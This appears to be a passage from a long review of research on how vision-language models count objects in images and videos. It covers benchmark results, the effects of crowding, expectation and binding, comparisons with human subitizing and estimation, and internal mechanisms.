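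Hou and colleagues used two sets of real photographs, FSC-147 and FSCD-LVIS, and a computer-generated set, SolidCount. They left out images with more than 40 objects. Each SolidCount image shows 8 to 40 simple solids, such as cubes and spheres, with almost no overlap. The table gives exact-match accuracy, with mean absolute error in brackets. For the general models, Hou and colleagues used whichever prompt worked best.

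| | FSC-147 (photographs) | SolidCount (generated) |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% (2.43) | 80% (0.41) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21% (3.39) | 61% (0.64) |
| GPT-5 | 20% (3.46) | 21% (2.07) |
| Qwen3-VL | 23% (3.66) | 30% (1.67) |
| **Specialised networks** | | |
| T2ICount | 38% (3.66) | 3% (67.53) |
| TFOC | 14% (7.78) | 3% (192.05) |
| PseCo | 1% (31.77) | 6% (253.85) |

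Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both sets. Second place on the photographs depends on the measure, because T2ICount gave the exact count more often than Claude but had a slightly larger average error.

On SolidCount, the specialised networks gave counts in the hundreds for pictures that had at most 40 objects. Half of the pictures had a checkerboard background, and the networks counted its squares as objects. Hou and colleagues had instructed them to count "geometric shapes", which include squares, so the instruction may partly explain the error. It can't be the whole explanation, because PseCo was off by an average of 101 even on plain grey fabric. The general models received similar instructions, but the checkerboard had little effect on their counts.

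Variety in shape also affected general models and specialised counting networks differently. Gemini's accuracy, averaged over several prompts, was 70% when the solids had many different shapes and 53% when they were more alike. Hou and colleagues suggest that general models may count an object twice, or skip one, when several look the same. T2ICount's accuracy was lower with varied shapes (1%) than with similar ones (6%), perhaps because specialised networks rely on the objects resembling one another.

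All seven systems did very badly on FSCD-LVIS, where even Gemini was right only 4% of the time. However, Hou and colleagues found that many of the dataset's reference counts were questionable, because some objects were cut off at the edge of the picture and some categories weren't countable. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the models' ability to count.

The specialised networks' one clear advantage on real photographs was that their errors grew more slowly as the number of objects rose. On FSC-147, each additional object added between 0.10 and 0.23 to their average error, compared with 0.24 to 0.32 for the general models. Going from 10 objects to 40 would add about 3 to 7 to the error of a specialised network and 7 to 10 to that of a general model. The comparison stopped at 40 objects, so it doesn't show which approach is better for images with several hundred.

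General models have since improved at locating objects as well. In the September 2026 tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 at object detection and Qwen 3.8-Max scored 87.0, both ahead of the specialised detector's 78.4.

In a June 2026 review of Claude Fable 5, Roboflow nevertheless wrote that a detector trained on a few hundred labelled images would beat any leading vision-language model at counting and cost much less to run. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because the networks that Hou and colleagues tested are meant to count any object from its name, whereas Roboflow was recommending a detector trained for one job. Training one is practical for a factory that photographs the same screws under the same lights every day, but not for someone who wants to count the chairs in a holiday photograph.

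Roboflow's leaderboard ranks only vision-language models, so it doesn't test the claim. The competition has also become much stronger since the review, which discussed a model that counts correctly 63.5% of the time. Cost still matters for large jobs. At high effort, Fable 5.2 takes about eight seconds and costs about two cents per photograph, or roughly $210 for 10,000.

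## What makes a model miscount?

A model might miscount the fruit on a market stall because the fruits touch, because there are several kinds, or because the cloth under them is patterned. We can't tell which from one photograph. Researchers therefore generate pictures with known counts and change one feature at a time. Many of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which counted much less accurately than the best models do now. The results are therefore better evidence of which pictures are hard than of how often a current model will fail.

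### Crowding and overlap

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested four models on BlindTest, seven tasks with simple lines and shapes. In one task, the models had to judge whether two filled circles of the same size overlapped or touched. GPT-4o was right 96% of the time when the gap between the circles was half a diameter, but only 18% when it was a twentieth of a diameter. A model that can't recognize two circles as separate will have trouble picking out the individual objects in a pile.

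One counting task showed five to nine interlocking circles in two rows, like the Olympic rings. The four models averaged 39% on these pictures and 31% on similar pictures of pentagons, although they could count circles that were far apart. They averaged 75% on squares nested inside one another without touching. But those pictures contained only two to five squares, so the models may have scored better because there were fewer shapes to count rather than because no edges crossed.

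Overlap doesn't fully explain the errors on circles. Gemini 1.5 Pro counted correctly in every picture with five circles and in none with six. When it miscounted a picture with more than five, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. All four models answered "five" much less often for pentagons. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the five-ringed Olympic logo was influencing the answers.

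The models also had trouble counting the rows and columns of an empty grid. GPT-4o counted correctly on 26% of empty grids and 53% of grids with a word in each cell. The researchers suggest that empty tables are rare in training data.

The best of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78% overall on BlindTest. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models scored 90% when they could crop and enlarge the pictures (cited in Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Vision Language Models are Biased*). That figure doesn't show how well the two models would do without cropping or enlarging them.

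### Several kinds of object at once

To count the apples in a bowl of mixed fruit, a model must sort the objects as well as count them. Guo, Huang and colleagues studied this in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) using VLMCountBench, a set of computer-generated pictures of triangles, squares and circles. The shapes were all the same size, with black outlines on a white background, and never overlapped. Each picture had one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each kind, and the model had to report a separate count for each kind.

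The table averages the results of the eight models. Relative error is the size of the miss divided by the true count.

| Kinds of shape | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 26–60% | 10% |
| Two | 40% | 21–56% | 12% |
| Three | 31% | 19–45% | 16% |

Even the best model was wrong 40% of the time when there was only one kind of shape, so the scores don't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that models count reliably in that case. Guo and colleagues also conclude that models fail when there are several kinds.

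The second half is uncertain too, because pictures with more kinds of shape also had more shapes. If each kind was equally likely to appear any number of times from 1 to 20, a picture with one kind had about 10 shapes on average and a picture with three kinds had about 32. Some or all of the drop in accuracy could come from crowding. A fairer test would keep the total the same and change only the mixture. GPT-6.1 listed 173 shapes perfectly but still gave wrong totals, so sorting isn't always the difficulty.

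Guo and colleagues also tried telling the models to count the left half of the picture, then the right half, and add the two counts. This lowered accuracy for seven of the eight models, though it is sensible advice for a person. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, fell from 60% to 47%.

### Wording, colour and texture

When Guo and colleagues gave the shapes random colours, GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V became more accurate, while Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B became less accurate. Varying the size of the shapes generally had less effect.

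Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, studied how texture and the wording of the question affect counting. They started with pictures of up to 50 black circles on a white background. They then changed one property at a time, such as the colour of the objects or the pattern behind them, while keeping every object in the same place. They also asked each question in several ways, from a general request to count the distinct objects to one that named their pattern, colour and shape.

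When the background had a pattern, naming the colour of the objects in the question cut the average relative error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 64% to about 21%. A likely reason is that a more general question leaves it unclear whether the dots or stripes in the background count as objects.

When the objects had a pattern, extra description in the question made the counts less accurate. The 32-billion-parameter version of the same model was right 24% of the time with the general question and 13% with the most detailed one. To answer the detailed question, a model has to work out which pattern, colour and shape belong to the same object, a task researchers call binding. The general question doesn't require this, because it asks for the total number of objects in the picture.

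The models also made larger errors when there were more objects. On plain coloured backgrounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's relative error was 4% with fewer than 10 objects and 45% with 40 to 50. Kimi-VL's rose from 2% to 20%.

Sengupta and colleagues then tried to improve the counts by changing the models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. In the most promising version, a separate program, SAM 3, outlined the objects. The researchers doubled the weights on visual tokens that covered an object, halved the weights on background tokens, and rescaled all the weights so they again added up to one. They did this only in the later layers of the language model.

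| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, generated pictures | 33% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, real photographs | 22% | 26% |
| Kimi-VL, generated pictures | 32% | 30% |
| Kimi-VL, real photographs | 16% | 14% |

These changes are small and go in opposite directions for the two models. The method has little practical use for counting, because anyone who has an outline of every object could count the outlines. Some of the cruder interventions sharply reduced accuracy. When the researchers removed nearly all attention to the text in every layer, Qwen3-VL-8B got no counts right.

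### Expectation

Most dogs have four legs, so a model can give the right answer for an ordinary photograph of a dog without counting. To test models when the usual answer is wrong, Vo and colleagues made 1,392 counterfactual images, including dogs with five legs, birds with three and Adidas shoes with four stripes. They used AI image generators for the animals and logos, and people discarded the unclear images. They drew the flags, boards and other diagrams with code.

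The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on a small set of unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17.05% on the altered ones.

To find out whether the wrong answers came from expectation, Vo and colleagues calculated a bias rate:

bias rate = (number of answers that match the expected answer) / (number of answers)

The bias rate includes only wrong answers that match the expected number, such as four legs for a five-legged dog, and leaves out other errors, such as six legs. The average bias rate was 75.7%, so expected answers made up most of the errors. The next table shows the results by topic, along with the accuracy of GPT-5, which the researchers tested later.

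| What the model had to judge | Accuracy, five models | Bias rate, five models | Accuracy, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one extra leg | 2% | 94% | 5% |
| Parts of altered logos | 6% | 93% | 15% |
| Stars or stripes on altered flags | 9% | 89% | 26% |
| Chess pieces, with one removed or replaced | 26% | 68% | 85% |
| Rows and columns of altered game boards | 2% | 93% | 18% |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | 51% | 49% | 48% |
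| Marks in one odd cell of a patterned grid | 22% | 43% | 18% |

The overall average of 17.05% slightly overstates how well the models count, because it includes the optical illusions. Those questions don't involve counting, and guessing would get half of them right. Without them, the five models average about 11%.

The animals were especially hard. The models counted the legs correctly on 1.01% of the three-legged birds and 2.50% of the five-legged mammals, and GPT-4.1 gave most of the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet miscounted the legs on every altered animal.

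The patterned grids show that an expectation can come from the image itself, not only from training. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models could not have learned the right numbers beforehand. In each grid, the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. More than half of the wrong answers about that cell gave the number that fit the pattern.

#### Removing the background

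Vo and colleagues suspected that the rest of the picture was prompting the models to give the expected answer. They tested this by cropping the animal pictures to the legs, cutting the logos out of their surroundings, and redrawing the other pictures without the familiar context. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%.

Without the familiar context, the models gave the expected answer less often, but correct answers replaced only about half of the expected ones that disappeared. The share of other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%, so the models still made many ordinary counting errors.

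#### Longer reasoning

Vo and colleagues also compared accuracy with the length of the models' reasoning, using Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of around 40%, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest chains of thought led away from the usual answer without leading to the right one. o3 answered 36% of the questions without any reasoning.

Vo and colleagues attribute the later fall to overthinking, but the comparison can't establish that. The models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. The longest category also contained few answers, including only one from o3.

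### Do altered images test counting?

Someone who glances at a picture of a five-legged dog and says it has four legs may still be able to count to five. The same could be true of a model, in which case these tests would measure whether it examines the picture rather than whether it can count.

GPT-5's results are good evidence that expectation is a large part of the problem. It counted the pieces correctly in 85% of the chess positions, many of which had about 30 pieces, but counted the legs correctly on only 5% of the animals, which never had more than five. If the difficulty were mainly in counting, the chessboards should have been harder.

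Warnings had mixed effects. Telling the five models to rely only on what was visible raised average accuracy by less than two points. In a stronger test, Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, though some of that gain could come from guessing "five" after the example. For o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Almost four fifths of its answers were now neither the usual number nor the right one, so the warning was not enough to make it count the legs correctly.

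Another control replaced the animals with plain rectangles, which have no usual number. LLaVA-OneVision, a very small model, had to distinguish four from five. It was right 66% of the time with rectangles and 50% with animals, where guessing would give 50%. Familiar animals made the task harder for this model, but it was poor at the task even without them. (A probe could distinguish four legs from five using the model's internal activations, so the information was not missing.)

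The pictures were clear enough for people who had more than a glimpse. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers, who got about 50% of the altered ones right after seeing them for a fifth of a second and 94% after two seconds. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by marking each object's position, got 74% of the altered animals right, which also suggests that the extra legs were visible.

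#### Results for newer models

GPT-5 (2025), the newest model that Vo and colleagues tested, averaged 30.7% accuracy across all seven topics. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a larger effect with different pictures. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of the counting questions correctly on the original pictures and 15.1% on the altered versions.

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026). It used 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one altered, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Most of the numbers were small so that counting itself would be easy. The models chose from four answers, with reasoning turned off.

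| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored highest of the models on the altered pictures, with 64.6%. Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both scored below the best open-weight models. The human scores are based on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, which Alzahrani and colleagues used, so one person working alone would probably make more mistakes.

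In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number of parts. They gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when a part had been removed, as with a three-legged dog, compared with 22% to 36% of the time when one had been added.

Accuracy on altered pictures also fell as the number of objects rose, from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't decline in this way, presumably because a model that recalls how many legs a spider has doesn't have to count them. High scores on ordinary pictures of familiar things are therefore weak evidence that a model can count.

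Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effect. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had been edited. When they turned reasoning on for four of the models and asked about the same pictures again, accuracy rose by 3.8 points. This is a fairer comparison than sorting answers by length. All four models were open-weight, so the result doesn't show how much reasoning would help Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

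### Habitual numbers in video

Models can also fall back on habitual numbers when nothing in the picture is familiar. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) found this in a test with 2,600 computer-generated videos. In each five-second video, a camera turns to show a group of identical, stationary cubes or spheres. There are 100 videos for each of 26 totals between 5 and 50.

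This balance is unusual. In the nine earlier video tests the researchers examined, the three most common answers accounted for 45% to 93% of the videos. A model that often gave those answers could score well on such a test without counting accurately.

Each of the 16 models received ten frames from every video. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 27.6% of its answers exactly right, followed by the much smaller LLaVA-Video-7B with 26.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 25.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for photographs. In 83% of the videos, at least one object leaves the view, so the model has to combine several frames without missing objects or counting them twice.

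LLaVA-Video-7B ranked high because it gave the same few numbers again and again. It was correct for 95% of the videos with 20 objects and 94% of those with 50, but for none of those with 40, because it never answered "40". It answered "20" for 716 videos, although only 100 videos had 20 objects, so that answer was correct about 13% of the time.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a much wider range of answers, although both still gave certain numbers noticeably more often than neighboring ones. Their accuracy depended mainly on the number of objects. GPT-5.4 counted correctly in 95% of the videos with five objects and 7% of those with 20. But its errors were usually small, and 70.5% of its answers were within about 10% of the true count.

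Chapus and colleagues also asked 20 people to count the objects in 104 of the videos, using the same ten frames but with no time limit. The participants were right 90.8% of the time. Their accuracy fell gradually from about 99% for the smallest groups of objects to 74% for groups of 50, without the sudden jumps between neighbouring numbers.

Rewording the question didn't remove those jumps. The researchers tried three wordings with LLaVA-Video-7B and two other open models. Overall scores changed by several points, but all three models still scored 0% on some totals, including 21, 29 and 41, with every wording.

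## Do models count the way people do?

When objects in a picture are hard to count, people can slow down and go through them one at a time. Budny and colleagues argue that models miscount largely because they have no good way to do this with a picture, though they can work step by step through the text they write. If this is right, models should make the most mistakes on the pictures that take people the longest to count.

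### Where people slow down

Budny and colleagues gave people and models the same pictures of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all one colour or all different colours. There were 100 pictures for each number in each of these four conditions, or 3,200 in total. People judged a fifth of the pictures, with at least ten people judging each one.

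The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged over all eight numbers. The two middle rows are for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. The last row is for three other models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4), which were trained to reason at length before answering.

| | Apart, one colour | Apart, different colours | Overlapping, one colour | Overlapping, different colours |
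|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.7% | 98.5% | 69.9% | 71.8% |
| Models, plain question | 85.0% | 91.3% | 43.9% | 61.7% |
| Models, asked to count step by step | 89.2% | 96.0% | 41.3% | 61.1% |
| Reasoning models | 95.6% | 99.7% | 43.9% | 72.1% |

As predicted, models did worst on the pictures that slowed people down most, those with more shapes or with overlapping shapes. The correlation between people's response times and the models' accuracy was −0.97. Budny and colleagues found the same pattern in two tasks that don't involve counting. The correlation was −0.73 for picking the odd one out of six geometric figures and −0.88 for judging whether a rotated letter was also mirrored.

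They write that people stayed accurate when shapes overlapped, but accuracy fell by almost 30 points. The contrast with models is clearer in the pictures with eight shapes. People were right on 74% of those with overlapping shapes of one colour, which is no worse than their average across all numbers of shapes. The models were right on 9.5% when asked the plain question. Overlap made the task harder for people, while extra shapes mostly slowed them down. Both led to more wrong answers from models.

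Giving overlapping shapes different colours improved the models' counting by about 18 points, but made no significant difference to people's. Budny and colleagues think this is because a model can name the shapes in its text ("the red one, the green one") to keep track of them. It can't do that with eight grey shapes, whereas a person can keep track of each one by its position.

The table gives some reason to doubt that naming is the whole explanation. Colour helped by 20 points when the models wrote out their count and by 18 points when they were asked the plain question. If only naming mattered, the difference should have been much larger. Different colours also make it easier to see where one shape ends and the next begins, which could help a model before it writes anything.

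#### Adding a serial process

Budny and colleagues also tested their idea by giving models more ways to work in steps. The reasoning models were 99.7% accurate on separate shapes of different colours. With tools to crop and rotate the image, OpenAI's o3 was right on all 100 pictures of eight separate shapes, whatever their colours. With eight overlapping shapes, it was right on only 10% of the one-colour pictures and 28% of the others, no better than without the tools.

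Budny and colleagues report that reasoning didn't significantly help with overlapping shapes either. That is clearly true for shapes of one colour, but with different colours the reasoning models scored 10 points more than the models without reasoning, and about the same as people. The two groups were different models, so the gain may not come from reasoning. It also didn't extend to the hardest pictures. With eight overlapping shapes of different colours, the reasoning models scored 29% and people 74%.

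These results are good evidence that working in steps helps when a model can name or crop each object. They are less informative about overlapping shapes, which gave the models the most difficulty. Budny and colleagues argue that text and cropping are the wrong kinds of step for these, because a crop can't isolate a shape that lies across another one. They may be right, but on this reading a lack of improvement doesn't count against their account, even though an improvement would support it. A stronger test would need a model that can attend to overlapping shapes one at a time. If that model still miscounted them, the lack of a serial process couldn't be the explanation.

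### What response times can show

A slow response isn't enough to tell why a task is slow. People would take longer over eight shapes if they attended to them one after another, but also if they processed all eight at once and had to divide a limited capacity among them. Overlap also hides edges, which could slow people down and mislead models without any serial process.

Response time may also just reflect how hard a task is. People were both slower and less accurate on overlapping shapes. In the geometry task, models tended to get the same problems wrong as people did (a correlation of 0.75).

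The correlation of −0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks. Its p-value is consistent with a calculation from only eight points, one for each number of shapes. As the number of shapes rises from one to eight, people take longer and models become less accurate. Two steady trends over the same eight steps will correlate almost perfectly, whatever causes them.

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) looked for signs of a serial process in models. Models don't have response times in the human sense, so Wick measured the number of tokens in their reasoning instead. In one task, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to count one to four Ts among Ls. GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Opus 96.7%. Both used more reasoning tokens when there were more Ts or more letters, and GPT-5.5 used over 1,000 on the most crowded pictures.

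Another of Wick's tasks shows why this may not be counting one by one, even though it looks like it. The models had to say whether there was a T among the Ls. When there was none, GPT-5.5's reasoning grew from about 80 tokens with four letters to 422 with 32. Opus wrote three or four tokens however many letters there were, and it was always right. The number of tokens measures how much a model writes before answering, and a model can apparently search a picture without writing anything about the search.

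Wick also concludes that models stay accurate where people would lose count. The experiment can't establish this, because no people took part in the counting task and no picture had more than four Ts.

### The binding account

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, argues more specifically that models miscount because the features of different objects interfere with one another.

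A network could have a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, such as one for red squares and another for blue circles. With many colours and shapes, it needs fewer codes if it has one for each colour and one for each shape and combines them. It can then also represent combinations that were not in its training data. But if a picture contains a red square and a blue circle, the codes for red, blue, square and circle are all active together, and the same four codes would fit a blue square and a red circle. Keeping track of which colour goes with which shape is called the binding problem.

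People who see a picture only briefly sometimes make binding errors, such as reporting a red square when the picture showed a green square and a red circle. Attending to one object at a time avoids these errors because the features of the other objects don't interfere.

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models always found a green circle among red ones, even with 50 red circles. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder, because each distractor shared a feature with the target. Accuracy on this second task was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose. The number of objects can't be the only cause of the errors, since it made no difference in the first task.

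In another test, the models described scenes of 10 to 15 shapes. They made more errors when a scene had many sets of three objects in which one pair shared a colour and another pair shared a shape. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could mix up their features and report a yellow X.

These results support the account for searching and describing, but the case for counting is weaker. Campbell and colleagues showed the models 1 to 20 objects and found that accuracy was high up to about five, then dropped sharply. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues reason that identical objects interfere the most because they share all their features.

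However, swapping features between identical red circles leaves the same number of identical red circles. To explain a miscount, the account also has to include binding features to places, so that two red circles in different places remain two objects, which is very close to individuation. The instructions also allow a simpler explanation, because the models had to describe each object before giving the total, and it is easier to describe twelve different objects without skipping or repeating one than twelve identical ones.

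#### Evidence from inside models

Later studies examined open models directly. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that models do have a way to bind features, using internal markers for an object's position that don't depend on what the object looks like. The researchers traced binding errors to failures of these markers. The markers resemble the pointers in Trick and Pylyshyn's theory of subitizing, but this doesn't imply that a model has only four of them.

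*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found the predicted interference in a small Qwen model. When the model searched for an object, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target.

They then studied Molmo-7B, an open model that learned to write down the coordinates of each object before giving a total. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention centred on that object, although nobody had trained the attention itself. To check that the attention affected the counting, the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence. The model then continued from the later object and skipped those in between. When they substituted the pattern for an earlier object, the model carried on with the objects it hadn't yet counted rather than starting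 again from the earlier one.

Molmo therefore moves from object to object and keeps a record of which ones it has counted, as people do when they count serially. The evidence for this is stronger than a correlation with response times, because the researchers changed the process and saw the output change. It shows that a vision-language model can learn to count serially, but not that models without this training do so.

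### Why one encoding is not a glance

Campbell and colleagues compare models to people who have to answer quickly. A model without image tools resembles such a person in that it encodes the picture only once. But the person sees fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, and once the picture disappears, they have to answer from a memory that holds little and fades.

A model has different limits. Its visual tokens cover the whole picture in the same detail and remain available while it writes its answer, so it is like someone who can keep looking at a photograph but can't magnify it. If it gives a number straight away, it computes that number through a fixed sequence of layers whether there are three objects or three hundred, while a person can take longer to count the larger group.

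Many current models reason before answering, even when they appear to answer immediately. Jia and colleagues asked models for a single number and found that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 hidden reasoning tokens first. For pictures with 150 dots, it used more than 3,000. Turning reasoning off can change the result considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini stayed at least 80% accurate up to seven dots with its normal reasoning, but only up to two with reasoning turned off.

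Reasoning may also affect rough judgements. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked 240 people and five models what share of 100 small shapes were squares. The two reasoning models' answers followed the true share in a more human-like way than the other three models' answers did.

A fair comparison would test people who get a brief view against models that can't reason before answering, and people who have plenty of time against models that can. Wick suggests limiting people's viewing time for this reason. Viewing time can determine whether people or models look better, since Vo and colleagues' volunteers counted the altered animals' legs far more accurately when they had two seconds instead of a fifth of a second.

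### The apparent limit at four

Many models are accurate up to about four objects and less accurate after that, much like people who don't have time to count. Some researchers have therefore asked whether models subitize.

#### Grading models like children

Testolin and colleagues applied the children's knower scale to models released between 2021 and 2023. Each picture showed 1 to 10 separate items of one kind, such as apples or dots. For example, a model qualified as a three-knower if it answered "three" for at least 67% of the pictures with three items and for fewer than half of the other pictures.

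Two older models, ViLT and BLIP-2, were only one-knowers. GPT-4V and Gemini came out as six-knowers, a grade that children skip.

In the published version, *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) instead graded both as four-knowers. GPT-4V's accuracy was 74% in both versions, so its answers probably hadn't changed. The published criteria have no grade between four-knower and full understanding, which may explain the difference. Without an intermediate grade, "four-knower" isn't good evidence of a limit at four.

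The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was also a four-knower, but it got 89% of the pictures right. Even if it made no mistakes up to four, it must have got about 82% of the pictures with five to ten items right. Someone who subitized up to four and estimated the rest with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would get about 36% of those right. Testolin and colleagues conclude that current models can't count at all, but human-like estimation doesn't explain Qwen's score.

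They also compared each model's pattern of answers with that of a simulated person who subitizes and estimates in this way. The correlations were high for the four best models, at 0.89 to 0.93. But a perfect counter's answers would also correlate with the simulated person's at about 0.8, since the simulated person's answers are mostly at or near the right number.

#### A larger range of numbers

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, tested seven open models on 10,800 computer-generated pictures with 1 to 100 objects. These are the average results for the four best models:

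| Number of objects | Accuracy | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 2% |
| 5 to 18 | 86% | 4% |
| 29 to 100 | 52% | 17% |

The models had to choose from a list of answers. Random guessing would have been right about one time in twelve, so the list was probably the twelve numbers in the test: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. That would make the larger numbers easier than they seem, because a model would only have to tell 46 from 29 and 74, not from 45 and 47.

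Someone who estimated with a Weber fraction of 0.15 and chose the nearest option would be right about 80% of the time for counts in the middle range (5 to 18) and 84% in the upper range (29 to 100). The models did slightly better than this in the middle range and much worse in the upper range. Under Weber's law, relative error should also stay about the same as counts increase, but the models' relative error roughly quadrupled.

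Fu and colleagues report that the models consistently underestimated numbers above 50. The test included only two such numbers, and for one of them, 100, the models had no higher option to choose.

Other parts of the experiment rule out a simple shortcut, judging the number of objects by the total area they cover. More objects ordinarily cover more of the page, but when Fu and colleagues kept the total area the same, the best models' accuracy rose slightly, from 77.8% to 79.1%. They also trained probes that could recover the number from early layers of the vision encoder, in both weak and strong models.

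#### Other explanations for small numbers

A model may do well with small numbers because they are common in its training data. Testolin and colleagues analysed the captions in two large image collections and found that the frequency of a number falls steeply as its size increases. The decline is less steep for round numbers such as 10, 20 and 30.

Habit certainly affected some older models. In *Seeing past words* (2020), 51% of the LXMERT model's wrong answers were "two", on a set where the numbers were fairly evenly spread. *SITUATE* (2026) reports that extra training raised CLIP's counting accuracy from 33% to 50%, and that it reached 76% only after Paiss and colleagues filtered the examples and balanced small and large numbers. They made both changes together, so balancing the numbers may not explain the whole gain.

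Frequency and subitizing may be compatible explanations. In Cheyette and Piantadosi's theory, people are exact with small numbers because they need them so often.

Small sets also give a model fewer chances to make a mistake. If a model has a 2% chance of missing each object, it will count four objects correctly 92% of the time, ten objects 82% of the time and 50 objects 36% of the time. It would do well on small sets even without a special mechanism for counting them.

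#### What would separate the explanations

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but the wrong answers can help:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subitizing, then estimation | Near perfect up to about four, then a sharp drop | Almost none up to four, then proportional to the number |
| Counting with occasional slips | A gradual decline from the start | Grows with the square root of the number |
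| Habits from training data | Uneven, with peaks at common and round numbers | Irregular, with answers bunched on favourite numbers |

Testolin and colleagues tested the spread in their 2024 version by fitting the equation

log(spread) = α + β × log(average answer)

Weber's law gives β = 1, while independent slips in counting would give β = 0.5. For GPT-4V, β was 0.98 for people, 1.07 for butterflies and 1.23 for clip-art cards, none significantly different from 1. For dots it was 0.73, which was significantly lower. Gemini's answers didn't fit the equation for most kinds of object, and BLIP-2's didn't fit it for any. Human estimates follow much the same pattern whatever the objects are, so these results match human estimation only partly at best.

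Even a good match with human counting wouldn't show that a model has a human-like sense of number in its vision. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found a Weber-like pattern when one language model compared numbers in text alone, though not in a second model, Mistral. A vision-language model could therefore get the pattern from its language model.

Results from newer models make a fixed limit at four unlikely. Jia and colleagues measured the largest number of dots up to which each of nine models stayed at least 80% accurate. It was 3 for xAI's Grok 4.20, 6 or 7 for five other models, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several of these models could reason before answering, so the higher figures are comparable to people's counting rather than their subitizing. But people's subitizing limit varies only a little around four,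 and these results don't suggest that models share a similar limit.

Some models can also switch between counting and estimating. Jia and colleagues examined 30 written answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash for pictures with 80 or more dots. In six of them, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it estimated the number of dots in each region of the picture and added the estimates. Only eight of those totals were exact.

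Children have to learn the principle that counting objects in a different order does not change the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash largely followed this principle. Its totals agreed 86% of the time when it tagged the dots in opposite orders, and 87% when it repeated the same order. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 44% and 65%. Part of that gap came from the model's greater difficulty with the reversed order, but a smaller effect remained when Jia and colleagues turned the picture upside down and let the model count in its usual order.

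## Where inside the model does the count go wrong?

Outside researchers can't read or change the activations of the best commercial models, so they study open ones. The models in these studies are fairly small or at least a generation old, and most of the pictures show simple shapes on a plain background.

A model that miscounts may have missed some of the objects, registered them all without adding them up, or formed the right total and then written a different number. Most of the studies find that models register the objects in simple pictures, but disagree about what goes wrong after that.

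### Why totals are awkward for attention

The vision encoder and the language model both pass information between tokens through attention. At each step, a token receives a weighted average of the vectors of other tokens, and the weights add up to one:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

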